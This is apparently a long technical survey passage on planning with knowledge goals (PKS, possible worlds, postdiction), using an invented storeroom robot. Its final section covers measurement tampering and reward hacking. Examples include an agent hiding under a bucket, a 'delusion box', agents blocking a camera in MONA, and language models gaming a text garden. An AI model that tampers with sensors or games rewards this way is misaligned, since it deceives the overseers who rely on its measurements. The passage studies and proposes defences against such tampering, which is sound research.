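The second version accepted the true claims but never rejected a false one, because no observation could establish that an object was missing. It made no mistakes, so anyone who looked only at its accuracy would have missed the problem. An agent that never treats absence as evidence avoids false negatives of this kind, but it also can't reach true negatives.

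In a harder test, users sometimes gave wrong answers or none, and one version of GAVA had an estimate of where objects usually are, based on training data, so that it could skip some inspections. The estimate reduced the average cost of actions and questions by 0.49 units in one group of 340 scenarios and by 0.595 in another of 308, on a scale where a single action counts as about 1. The agent made four mistakes in each group. Since a complete listing always settled a claim correctly, the mistakes must have come from decisions based on the estimate or on a user's reply.

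The test didn't show that inspecting is better than asking. GAVA's total penalty, including 6 for each mistake, was 0.208 lower than that of a policy that used the same estimates and could ask but not inspect. The 95% interval ran from 0.630 lower to 0.224 higher, so the difference could be zero.

GAVA sets a strict standard for evidence of absence, but it doesn't always require the agent to get that evidence. If inspecting would take too much effort, the agent asks or guesses. This is reasonable in ALFWorld, where a wrong guess usually means a wasted trip to a cabinet, and every method in the tests eventually completed every task. It would be riskier for the softbot with /thesis. A designer could set a very high penalty for deleting a file that has no backup, but the softbot would still skip the listing if it thought /thesis was unlikely enough to contain such a file. A rule requiring an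 LCW record before deletion would apply regardless of that estimate.

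## Planners that must know the outcome was avoided

GAVA may guess when inspecting would take too much effort, and the softbot needed an extra rule to make it list a directory before deleting files. A designer can instead make knowledge part of the goal. A storeroom robot with the goal K¬leak must know by the end of the evening that there is no leak, so a plan that leaves it unsure fails. Planning with goals about knowledge is called epistemic planning. Ronald Petrick and Fahiem Bacchus of the University of Toronto built a system for it called PKS (Planning with Knowledge and Sensing), which describes every action by how it changes the agent's knowledge.

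### Knowledge as a set of possible worlds

The usual account of knowledge in planning comes from Moore's *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (1985). Most planners of the time checked only whether an agent was physically able to carry out a plan. An agent may be able to turn the dial of a safe, but it can't follow the plan "dial the combination" without knowing the combination. If the combination is written on a piece of paper, the agent can read it first and then dial.

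To describe what an agent knows, Moore used possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things might be. Let W be the set of worlds that fit everything the agent knows. Then:

```
K P       P is true in every world in W
K ¬P      P is false in every world in W
neither   P is true in some worlds in W and false in others
```

The actual world must always be in W. This makes K factive, because whatever is true in every world in W is also true in the actual one. The assumption better suits settings where sensing is reliable. Bacchus, in *Representations to Support Planning, Sensing, and Execution under Incomplete Knowledge*, gives the Unix command `ls` as a sensing action whose results a planner can take to be accurate. But a robot's camera can be wrong, and then what its program labels "known" may be false.

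Scherl and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem*, work out Moore's idea in the situation calculus, a logic for describing sequences of actions. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, simplify it further by keeping track of just two things, the actual state s and the set W of states the agent thinks it may be in. An action changes them as follows:

```
ordinary action a     s becomes a(s)
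                      W becomes { a(w) : w in W }

sensing action for f  s stays the same
                      W becomes { w in W : w agrees with s about f }
```

An ordinary action changes every world the agent considers possible, since the agent doesn't know which one it is in. A sensing action doesn't change the world, but it rules out the possible worlds that are inconsistent with what the agent observes.

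The robot in the storeroom starts with two worlds, one in which the drum leaks and one in which it is sound:

| What the robot does | Worlds left if the drum was leaking | Worlds left if the drum was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leaking, sound | Leaking, sound |
| Inspects | Leaking | Sound |
| Repairs | Sound | Sound |

Inspecting the drum rules out one of the two worlds that the robot considers possible. Repairing it leaves both worlds possible but makes the drum sound in each.

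### How PKS keeps track of what the agent knows

Listing the worlds soon becomes impractical. Ten drums that may or may not leak already give 1,024 of them. Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, therefore have PKS store statements about the agent's knowledge in four databases:

| Database | What it holds | Example from the storeroom |
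|---|---|---|
| Kf | Facts the agent knows, positive or negative | ¬leak |
| Kw | Statements that the agent will know to be true or know to be false | leak, after a planned inspection |
| Kv | Quantities whose value the agent will know | The pressure in the drum, after a planned reading |
| Kx | Lists of statements of which exactly one is true | Either drum A or drum B leaks, but not both |

PKS doesn't make the closed-world assumption about Kf. If the database contains neither "leak" nor "¬leak", the robot doesn't know that there is no leak.

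The second database, Kw, lets PKS plan to find something out. The result of an inspection isn't available during planning, but the robot will know it afterwards, so PKS adds "leak" to Kw. After the inspection step, but not before, the plan may branch on whether there is a leak. Son and Baral illustrate what goes wrong without this restriction, using a door that jams if pushed while locked. The plan "if the door is unlocked, push it; otherwise flip the lock and then push" would open the door, but an agent that doesn't know whether the door is locked can't follow it.

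Entries in Kw can contain variables. A planned `ls` adds to Kw the statement that file f is in the directory, for every f, so PKS can plan on having complete information about the directory. This serves the same purpose as the softbot's LCW record, except that PKS can use it before the command runs. Kv works similarly for values. PKS can solve Moore's problem with the plan "read the combination, then dial it" before it knows any of the digits.

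Here is the storeroom in a simplified version of PKS's notation:

```
inspect   condition: not Kw(leak)    effect: add leak to Kw
repair    condition: none            effect: add ¬leak to Kf
goal      K(¬leak)
```

The condition on "inspect" copies one that Petrick and Bacchus use, and it stops the robot from checking something it already knows. PKS starts with empty databases, so the robot doesn't yet know that there is no leak. PKS can then add any action whose conditions are met, or a branch on anything in Kw. Suppose it adds "inspect" and then branches on "leak". This makes two copies of the databases, one with "leak" added to Kf and the other with "¬leak" added to Kf. The second copy already meets the goal, and the first does after a repair. PKS accepts a plan only if every branch meets the goal, as both do here.

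Actions can also remove knowledge. In one of Petrick and Bacchus's examples, an agent is holding a box that it knows isn't broken, but it doesn't know whether the box is fragile. If the agent drops the box, PKS deletes "¬broken" from Kf but doesn't add "broken", because the box may have survived. If a storeroom robot dropped a drum, the same treatment would delete "¬leak". A robot with the goal K¬leak would then have to inspect or repair the drum, whereas the Jason robot could ignore the accident.

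### Four goals for the storeroom

PKS doesn't force anyone to use K¬leak. Its goals can contain K(leak), K(¬leak), Kw(leak) or the negation of any of these, so a programmer could also write "not K(leak)", which asks only that the robot not know of a leak. The table compares this goal with three others, including plain ¬leak, which is about the drum and not about the robot's knowledge. (The comparison is an application of PKS's goals to the invented storeroom.)

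| At closing time | not K(leak) | ¬leak | K¬leak | Knows whether there is a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drum is sound and the robot knows it | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| The drum is sound but the robot doesn't know | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The drum is leaking and the robot knows it | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| The drum is leaking but the robot doesn't know | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

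K¬leak is the only one of the four that requires both a sound drum and a robot that knows it. If inspections and repairs always work, and the costs and the 30% chance of a leak are as before, each plan meets the goals on the following share of evenings:

| What the robot does | Average cost | not K(leak) | ¬leak | K¬leak | Knows whether |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 0 | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
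| Inspects and never repairs | 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Inspects and repairs any leak | 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repairs without inspecting | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the goal is "not K(leak)", PKS returns a plan with no steps because its empty databases already satisfy the goal. So a planner that represents knowledge explicitly can still meet a goal by not knowing, if the goal allows it. A "knows whether" goal is better, but the shortest plan that always meets it is to inspect the drum and leave any leak alone.

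Suppose the goal is plain ¬leak, and the owner grades the robot on what she finds when she checks the drum at closing time. An idle robot then passes on 70% of evenings by luck. But a planner that accepts only guaranteed plans needs the drum to be sound at the end in every world it considers possible, and a robot that has carried out such a plan knows that the drum is sound. For this kind of planner, ¬leak and K¬leak therefore select the same plans. The K matters when someone scores the robot on results, or when its planner accepts plans that might fail.

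Two of the plans always meet K¬leak. Inspecting first costs 3.5 on average, and repairing regardless costs 5. If the chance of a leak is p, inspecting first costs 2 + 5p on average, so the robot should skip the inspection when p is above 0.6. PKS can't make this comparison because it has no model of probability. If it tried shorter plans first, it would find "repair" before the plan with a branch and stop.

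### Knowing without looking

The plan to repair regardless shows that a robot can come to know something without observing it. A conformant plan uses no sensing and succeeds from every possible starting state. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, give the example of a surgical instrument that may or may not be sterile. Testing it could be difficult, but sterilising it is simple and ensures that it is sterile. They think plans with sensing make most sense when looking takes few resources and acting takes many or is dangerous.

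This works for the drum because a repair has the same result whether or not there was a leak. Many of the standard examples in which an agent has to look involve an action that toggles something. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) describes a security robot that has to make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is shut but not whether it is locked, and its only relevant action locks the window if it is unlocked and unlocks it if it is locked. However many times the robot does this, it is as uncertain as before.

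*Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, by Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, describes a robot that must change a halogen bulb. If the lamp is on when the robot screws in the bulb, the heat burns out the robot's circuits. The robot can turn the switch, but without looking it can't tell whether that turns the lamp off or on. Son and Baral give an example with the same structure, in which a lock must be in the right position before the agent disarms a bomb. In both examples, the agent only needs to look once to work out the rest.

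The agent also has to know what its action does. Michael Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot* separates the effects of an action from what a robot knows about them. In one example, a robot called Dumbie stands in front of a closed door, next to a button. Pressing the button would open the door, but Dumbie knows only that the button has something to do with the door. After pressing it, Dumbie considers it possible that the door opened or that nothing happened. It has no sensor in this example, so it can never know that the door is open. A storeroom robot that didn't know what its repair kit was for could likewise fix the drum and still fail to meet K¬leak.

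Unreliable actions cause a similar problem. Lobo and colleagues treat sensing and random outcomes as opposites, since sensing adds knowledge and an action such as tossing a coin removes it. Suppose a repair stops a leak only nine times in ten, and the robot knows this. Repairing without looking leaves both worlds in W, so it no longer meets K¬leak. Two blind repairs reduce the chance of a leak to 0.3%, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but K¬leak still isn't met because K doesn't distinguish a 0.3% chance of a leak from a 30% chance.

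The robot would have to inspect after each repair and try again if the drum still leaked. Each round of repair and inspection costs 7, and a leaking drum needs 1/0.9 rounds on average, so the plan's expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 7/0.9, or about 4.33. The plan has no fixed length, because no number of repairs guarantees success. Lobo and colleagues' language can express such loops, but a planner that allows only sequences and branches can't guarantee that the drum gets fixed. For many storerooms, a goal such as "make the chance of a leak less than 1%" would be more sensible.

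### Goals that no plan can meet

Thielscher's other robot, Blindie, knows exactly what its button does but can't see. The button opens a closed door and closes an open one. Blindie stands in front of an open door and may go through only if it knows the door is open.

Thielscher proves by induction that Blindie will never get in. At the start, the door is open in one of Blindie's possible worlds and closed in another. Pressing the button swaps the two, so there is still one of each after any number of presses. Blindie can only press buttons, so it never knows whether the door is open.

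The bus driver whose view was blocked also had a goal that could keep her waiting forever. A proof like Thielscher's can reveal this problem before anyone builds the robot, and it shows that Blindie needs a door sensor or a second button that always opens the door. Changing the goal would be easier, but if Blindie only had to not know that the door was closed, it could set off at once and would sometimes walk into a closed door.

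An agent can sometimes meet a knowledge goal without a sensor. The storeroom robot could meet K¬leak without a camera by repairing the drum every evening. It would need a camera only if its actions couldn't put the drum in a known state.

### Known at the end and known throughout

A plan can satisfy the goal K¬leak at closing time even if there was a leak at noon. *Extending the Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, by Petrick and Bacchus, describes a later version of PKS in which each condition in a goal can apply to the end of the plan, the start, or every state. The planner can also use later observations to revise what it knows about earlier states, which Petrick and Bacchus call postdiction.

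In their example, an agent has a healthy lawn and a bottle of liquid that may be poisonous. The agent pours some of the liquid on the lawn and then looks at the grass. If the grass is dead, something killed it after the plan began. Only pouring poisonous liquid could have done that, so the liquid is poisonous. If the grass is alive, the liquid isn't poisonous. Either way, the agent also learns whether the liquid was poisonous at the start, because pouring doesn't change that.

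Moore had described the same kind of inference with litmus paper. Someone can learn from the paper's colour whether a solution is acid only if they know that the paper was in the solution and how litmus works.

Postdiction makes "known throughout" ambiguous, and Petrick and Bacchus distinguish two readings:

- At noon, the robot knows that there is no leak at noon.
- At closing time, the robot knows that there was no leak at noon.

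PKS uses the second. Suppose the robot does its rounds and inspects the drum only at closing time. If it finds the drum sound and none of its actions could have stopped a leak, PKS infers that the drum was sound all day. One inspection therefore shows whether the drum leaked at any point in the plan. That may be enough for an owner who wants a reliable report in the evening, but it wouldn't help a robot that had to decide at noon whether it was safe to light a burner.

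No plan could guarantee the drum was sound all day, though, because it may have been leaking from the start. If the robot knew the drum was sound in the morning, it could meet that stronger goal by avoiding any action that might damage the drum.

These inferences assume that only the agent changes the world, and Petrick and Bacchus warn that this assumption needs care when other agents or nature can intervene. The assumption is often false in the storeroom. If the drum leaks at noon and an employee repairs it at two, an inspection at closing time will lead PKS to conclude that there was never a leak. The condition on "inspect" may also keep the robot from looking again, because a robot that found the drum intact in the morning counts as still knowing this in the evening. A designer could fix that by making the knowledge expire, as the softbot's beliefs did.

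Conditions on every state are also useful when an agent should find something out without changing it. Golden's language expressed this requirement with "initially" and "hands-off". In another of Petrick and Bacchus's examples, an agent has to learn the colour of a door and can either look at it or paint it. The goal requires that there is one colour the agent knows the door had in every state. Looking meets this goal. Painting tells the agent the door's final colour, but postdiction can't establish that the door was that colour before it was painted, so PKS rejects that plan.

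The lawn example also shows that finding out can do harm. Looking at the lawn is a sensing action as Lobo and colleagues define it, because it has no effect on the world. But the agent learns nothing from looking unless it first pours the liquid on the lawn, which is not a sensing action because it can kill the lawn. If the goal is only to know whether the liquid is poisonous, PKS immediately finds the plan to pour and look, which kills the lawn if the liquid is poisonous. Requiring the agent to also know at the end that the lawn is alive would rule out this plan, because it fails in the branch where the liquid is poisonous. No other plan would work with the actions in the example, so the designer would have to choose between finding out whether the liquid is poisonous and keeping the lawn safe.

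The same choice could arise in the storeroom. Suppose the drum is sound in the morning but may have a weak seam, and the only way to find out is to raise the pressure, which makes a weak seam leak. The robot's goal is to know whether the seam is weak and to know at closing time that there is no leak. It could raise the pressure, check for a leak, and repair the drum if necessary. This plan would meet the goal even if solvent had covered the floor for an hour, but it would fail if the goal required the drum to be sound throughout.

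### What planning with knowledge costs

Reasoning about knowledge takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible states of knowledge. If n facts can each be true or false, the world has 2ⁿ possible states. An agent's knowledge corresponds to a set of those states, and Son and Baral calculate that there are 2 to the power of (2ⁿ + n) combinations of an actual state and such a set. For ten drums, that is about 10³¹¹. Son and Baral therefore propose approximations that record only whether the agent knows each fact to be true, knows it to be false, or doesn't know. That leaves 3ⁿ possibilities, or 59,049 for ten drums.

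PKS saves effort in a similar way. Petrick and Bacchus tested it on a standard puzzle in which one of several packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. Each dunk clogs the toilet until someone flushes it, and in the hardest version the agent doesn't know which toilets are clogged at the start. With 100 packages and 60 toilets, there are more than 2⁶⁰ possible starting states. PKS found a plan in 11.54 seconds on a 450 MHz computer, without considering which package holds the bomb or which toilets are clogged. The agent can't know that a package is harmless until it has dunked it, so, as in the "repair regardless" plan, it treats them all, dunking every package and flushing before each one if necessary.

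The drawback of this saving is that PKS can't represent everything an agent might know. If the agent pours two unknown liquids on the lawn and the grass dies, at least one liquid must be poisonous. PKS can't store that conclusion, because Kx requires exactly one statement in a list to be true, and both liquids might be poisonous.

The storeroom shows how this can affect the choice of plan, although this is an inference from PKS's rules. So far, "repair" has meant "make the drum sound", but a programmer might reasonably describe it as "if there is a leak, stop it". With possible worlds, the two descriptions are equivalent. The leaking world becomes sound and the sound world stays sound, so the robot knows that there is no leak. But PKS adds the effect of a conditional action only if the robot knows that the condition holds. A robot that hasn't looked doesn't know that there is a leak, so PKS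 wouldn't add "¬leak". It would miss the plan that repairs without inspecting, but would still find the plan that inspects first.

Petrick and Bacchus report that PKS's inferences are sound but incomplete. PKS may fail to infer that the robot would know something, but it won't infer knowledge that the robot would lack. For the goal K¬leak, this is the safer kind of mistake, because the planner may reject a good plan but won't accept one that leaves the robot ignorant, as long as the programmer has described the actions correctly.

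Researchers have also used answer sets to find plans with sensing. Tu and colleagues' planner, ASCP, translates a planning problem into a logic program whose answer sets correspond to plans. Its approximate state of knowledge is a set of literals, so for each fact it can contain "leak", "¬leak" or neither, much like the school bus's program. One plan for the security robot looks like this:

```
check the window
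  open    →  do nothing
  closed  →  flip the lock
  locked  →  do nothing
```

The plan can safely do nothing about an open window because the robot already knows that the window isn't open. The plan would also be correct if it flipped the lock of an unlocked window three times, since the goal doesn't rule out wasted effort.

Tu and colleagues compare how hard planning is under the two accounts of knowledge. For plans of limited length, planning with the approximation is NP-complete, so finding a plan can take a very long time, but checking a proposed plan is quick. With full possible worlds, the same problem is Σ₂P-complete, which researchers believe is harder, because even checking a plan may mean considering a huge number of starting states. The approximation doesn't draw every valid conclusion, but this caused little trouble on the standard test problems in their experiments.

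Another way to limit the computation is to restrict what actions can do. Babaian and Schmolze's *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* describes a warehouse robot that may lift a box only if it knows that nothing inside is fragile. The robot knows that no box contains fragile goods, except for one box and possibly a new arrival. It doesn't need a list of everything in the warehouse to conclude that any other box is safe to lift. PSIPLAN, the paper's formalism for representing knowledge and actions, lets a planner draw every valid conclusion of this kind and update its knowledge efficiently after each action. In exchange, PSIPLAN doesn't allow conditional effects, so a programmer couldn't describe a repair as "if there is a leak, stop it".

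None of these planners optimises for timing, but a robot with a fixed closing time has to fit its inspections into the day. *Temporal Planning with Incomplete Knowledge and Perceptual Information* (Carreno, Petillot and Petrick) combines branching plans with constraints on time and on quantities such as fuel or battery charge.

Planning is harder still with several agents. Dynamic epistemic logic extends possible worlds to cover what agents know about each other, and it describes each action partly by who can observe it. If a manager watches from across the room as the robot inspects the drum, the manager learns that the robot knows whether the drum leaks, but doesn't learn whether it does. A goal could require the manager to know that the drum is sound, which the robot might achieve by reporting its result. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that, with several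 agents and no restrictions on the actions, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. With a single agent, as in the storeroom, an algorithm can always determine this, though it may take a long time.

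## Agents that cover the camera: why a knowledge requirement can still reward tampering

Knowledge is factive, meaning that only true things can be known, so if a robot meets the goal K¬leak, the drum isn't leaking. But a program can test only a stored stand-in for knowledge, such as a flag or a probability that the robot computed from evidence. If the robot can change the evidence without changing the drum, it can pass the test while the drum leaks. Researchers call this measurement tampering, which means making measurements indicate a good outcome without bringing it about. Much of the early work on it used thought experiments and small simulated worlds.

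### Closed eyes, a bucket and a blocked camera

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and can earn full reward by closing its eyes. Like the storeroom robot, it meets its goal by not knowing, and requiring explicit evidence that there are no messes would prevent this.

The next example comes closer to making that demand. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small grid worlds, including one where an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent earns reward for the number of plants that look watered, while a hidden score counts the plants that are actually watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head, so it can't see any dry plants and interprets them all as watered. The rule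 "¬train ← not train" turned a blocked view into an explicit "no train" in the same way. If the agent spent a full episode of 100 steps under the bucket, every plant would look watered to it, although fewer than 5% of the plants that were wet at the start would still be wet.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to earn a high reward by changing what they observed, but did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling a misleading reward. They also ask how an agent could tell the bucket from a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. An agent could probably learn the difference, because the dry plants reappear when it leaves the bucket's square, but it wouldn't earn more reward by using what it learned.

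Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the garden to four language models. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps:

| Model | Average observed reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Best possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

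The model with the lowest observed reward watered the most plants. The gaps in the other three rows are consistent with agents spending time under the bucket, but they are weak evidence that the models meant to deceive anyone. The prompts didn't mention tomatoes, a goal or a reward, so a model could have walked onto the bucket's square without knowing what the square did. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar misunderstanding in another of their worlds, where a model scored well for not resisting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown square for something to collect.

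An older thought experiment gives the agent complete control over its observations. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Every observation passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to replace it with any other. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

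| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as early as possible, a goal defined by its observations | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | What its observations teach it about the world | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to set its reward to 1, the maximum. If its average reward without the box would be r, it will do so by the time it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

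A robot with a goal test for "no leak" most resembles the goal-seeking agent, since its success depends only on what it observes. The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone because it can't learn anything new from its own program. But it isn't a model for the goal K¬leak, because it seeks information of any kind and would have no more reason to repair the drum than to watch it leak.

The most recent of these worlds, from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), contains an actual camera. It is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner, adapted from a puzzle by Stuart Armstrong. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, but the designers want only one box in the hole. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Otherwise the episode continues, so the rule treats "no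 box seen" as "no box".

If the intended plan takes 8 steps, it earns 0.92. The agent can instead push one box into the camera's line of sight and then get both boxes into the hole, which earns 1.80 if it takes 20 steps. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to do this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) puts the rate at 91.5% in the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network agent.

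Farquhar and colleagues' own training method, MONA, brought the rate down to 0.0%, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and the second box's reward comes too late to be credited to that step. But the overseer's estimates in this experiment came from a plan that already solved the task properly. When Heath replaced them with estimates learned by a program, the best version never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to do either.

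### What a silent sensor shows

A sensor can mislead even if nobody touches it. Suppose the storeroom has a floor sensor that reports at closing time. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of a leak is 0.3, as before. The sensor raises an alarm for 90% of leaks and, by mistake, on 5% of evenings without one. Bayes' rule gives:

```
P(silent)           = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10   = 0.695
P(no leak | silent) = (0.7 × 0.95) / 0.695      = 0.957
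P(no leak | alarm)  = (0.7 × 0.05) / 0.305      = 0.115
```

The sensor is silent on 69.5% of evenings, and its silence raises the probability that there is no leak from 0.7 to 0.957. A designer might reasonably treat 95% as close enough to knowledge and have the program set a flag, "known: no leak", whenever the sensor is silent. The flag will be wrong on 4.3% of the evenings when it is set, so it isn't factive, but it is much better than guessing.

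Now suppose the robot covers the sensor. A covered sensor is always silent, so the program sets the flag every evening. The drum hasn't changed, so the chance that it is sound is still 0.7. The flag is wrong on 30% of evenings, but anyone who relies on the old calculation still thinks it has a 95.7% chance of being right.

Evidence from an untampered sensor can't raise the average belief this way. The average of the two probabilities above, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 0.695 × 0.957 + 0.305 × 0.115 = 0.7, the same as before anyone looked. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the principle with a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change my belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Their example of self-delusion is deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.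 Covering the sensor raises the average from 0.7 to 0.957 without any change in the drum, which is possible only because the calculation no longer describes the sensor.

### When covering the sensor pays

Whether the robot gains from this depends on what the goal test reads. Suppose covering the sensor takes 0.5 units of effort and a repair takes 5 and always works. The program also sets the flag after a repair. The table compares a test that reads the flag with a test that requires the robot's own probability of "no leak" to be at least 0.95, where the robot remembers everything it has done:

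| What the robot does | Average cost | Passes on the flag | Passes on its own belief | Evenings that end with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sensor alone, never repairs | 0 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Repairs after each alarm | 1.525 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Repairs every evening | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Covers the sensor, never repairs | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 30% |

If the test reads the flag, covering the sensor is the easiest way to pass every time. Covering it doesn't help if the test uses the robot's own belief, because the robot knows that a covered sensor would be silent with or without a leak, so its probability stays at 0.7.

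Tampering therefore helps the robot pass the test in three situations. The test may read a flag or a sensor directly. The robot may forget that it covered the sensor, in which case it will treat the sensor's silence as real evidence and arrive at 0.957. Or the test may depend on someone else's belief, such as that of a manager who reads the sensor from an office and doesn't know it is covered.

A Jason robot that covered the sensor at noon and made no mental note could forget by closing time that it had done so. If it could predict this at noon, and its planner judged plans by the beliefs it would hold at closing time, it would have a reason to cover the sensor and not make the note.

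The required probability has to be higher than the robot's initial one, even if the robot has a perfect memory. If the designer asks for only 65%, a robot that ignores the sensor passes every evening with its initial 70%. A robot that reads the sensor gets an alarm on 30.5% of evenings, and then fails unless it makes a repair. The robot would again have a reason not to look, even though the goal requires a positive belief that there is no leak. If the designer asks for 95%, a robot with no information fails, so it has to look or repair.

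### Scoring the predicted state of the drum

One repair is to compute the score from the robot's best estimate of the world instead of from a sensor reading. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, then compute its score from the state of that model. In the storeroom, the score could be the probability that the drum is sound. The history includes covering the sensor, so the model still gives a probability of 0.7, and the robot gains nothing from tampering.

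Hibbard tested the idea on paper with an agent that has to guess a hidden on/off variable at every step. The variable is one of three that change in a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent can observe the other two, and it can also overwrite those observations with any values. Hibbard shows that the agent won't overwrite them, because without the real values it can't notice slips, so its guesses get worse and its expected score falls.

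Hibbard's paper acknowledges that its result has limits. The result rests on worked examples and doesn't prove anything about agents in general. It also depends on the world staying a little unpredictable. If the pattern always held, an agent that had learned it could predict the hidden variable forever, and blinding itself would not lower its score.

The storeroom robot has less reason to protect its sensor than Hibbard's agent, because it needs a reading only if it would act on it. Suppose each evening that ends with a leak costs the owner L units, and the robot minimises her losses plus its own effort:

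```
never repair               0.3 × L
repair after each alarm    1.525 + 0.03 × L
repair every evening       5
```

The sensor is worth using if L is between about 5.6 and 116. Below that range, the robot does better by accepting the leaks, and above it, by repairing the drum every evening without waiting for an alarm. Covering the sensor doesn't help at any value of L. Scoring the drum's predicted state therefore removes the reason to tamper, but outside the middle range the robot has no reason to remove a cloth that someone else left on the sensor.

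Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Here are the two ways of scoring the storeroom robot, in simplified form:

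```
reward from the reading:   cover  → sensor → reading → reward
reward from the drum:      repair → drum → reward
```

If the reward depends only on the drum, any path from "cover" to the reward must go through what the robot does in response to the reading. This method can rule out an incentive when there is no path, but finding a path shows only that an incentive may exist.

No program has direct access to the drum, so the reward has to come from the agent's beliefs about it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area. It sees four squares at a time and can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square. An agent whose reward depends on what it sees can fill all four squares with fakes and walk to the goal area. The fakes needn't help if the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, because it saw the real diamonds before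 it altered its view and its model can keep track of where they are.

This works under several conditions:

- Whatever computes the reward has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. That is easy with a stored probability of a leak but hard with a neural network, where nobody may know which numbers represent the drum.
- Some possible observation has to reveal the truth. If the sensor had been under a cloth since the day of its installation, a model trained to predict its readings could predict silence perfectly without representing leaks at all.
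- The agent's beliefs must affect the world only through its actions. Everitt and colleagues call such beliefs private.

The agent's model also has to be right about what its actions do. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but considers it a separate and much simpler problem, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in trouble anyway. The two problems are harder to separate for avoidance goals. The learning agent with the power button would have cut off its floor sensor just as often if its reward had come from its own estimate of the pipe, because that estimate was wrong.

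### Forbidding changes to the sensor

A designer who wants to forbid the robot to interfere with the sensor, much as Golden's "hands-off" goals forbade the softbot to change a fact, must define what counts as interfering, which is difficult. In Farquhar and colleagues' grid, the agent's job is to move a box, and it moves the box to a square where it blocks the camera's view. A rule that protected only the camera itself would permit this, because the agent never touches the camera.

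Everitt and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they define tampering. A camera facing a photograph still works as before, since it shows whatever is in front of it, but the relationship between its picture and the things the designer cares about has changed. They therefore define tampering as pushing that relationship outside its intended range. The range has to allow some variation, because a robot changes what its camera shows every time it turns its head.

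An agent can also exploit a fault that it didn't cause. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe agents that prefer states in which a sensory error happens to give them the maximum reward. If the floor sensor didn't work in one corner, the robot could roll the drum there without altering the sensor.

A ban could instead depend on the agent's whole record of actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a reward function with access to the full history can always avoid this kind of tampering by withholding reward as soon as the agent departs from that way of acting. In the diamond example, it would reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. They admit that a designer who could write that rule might as well program the steps directly. A practical rule would have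 to recognise finished work without prescribing every move, so the designer would again have to decide which moves count as tampering.

Everitt and Hutter have a more general criterion that doesn't require a list of forbidden actions. Their agent uses its rewards as evidence about what its designers want. It may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe afterwards match those that an undistorted signal would give in the resulting state. Applied to the floor sensor (which is an extension of their idea, not an example they give), the check would look like this:

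| Action | Silence expected from a working sensor | Silence the robot predicts | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 69.5% | 69.5% | Yes |
| Repairs the drum | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| Covers the sensor | 69.5% | 100% | No |

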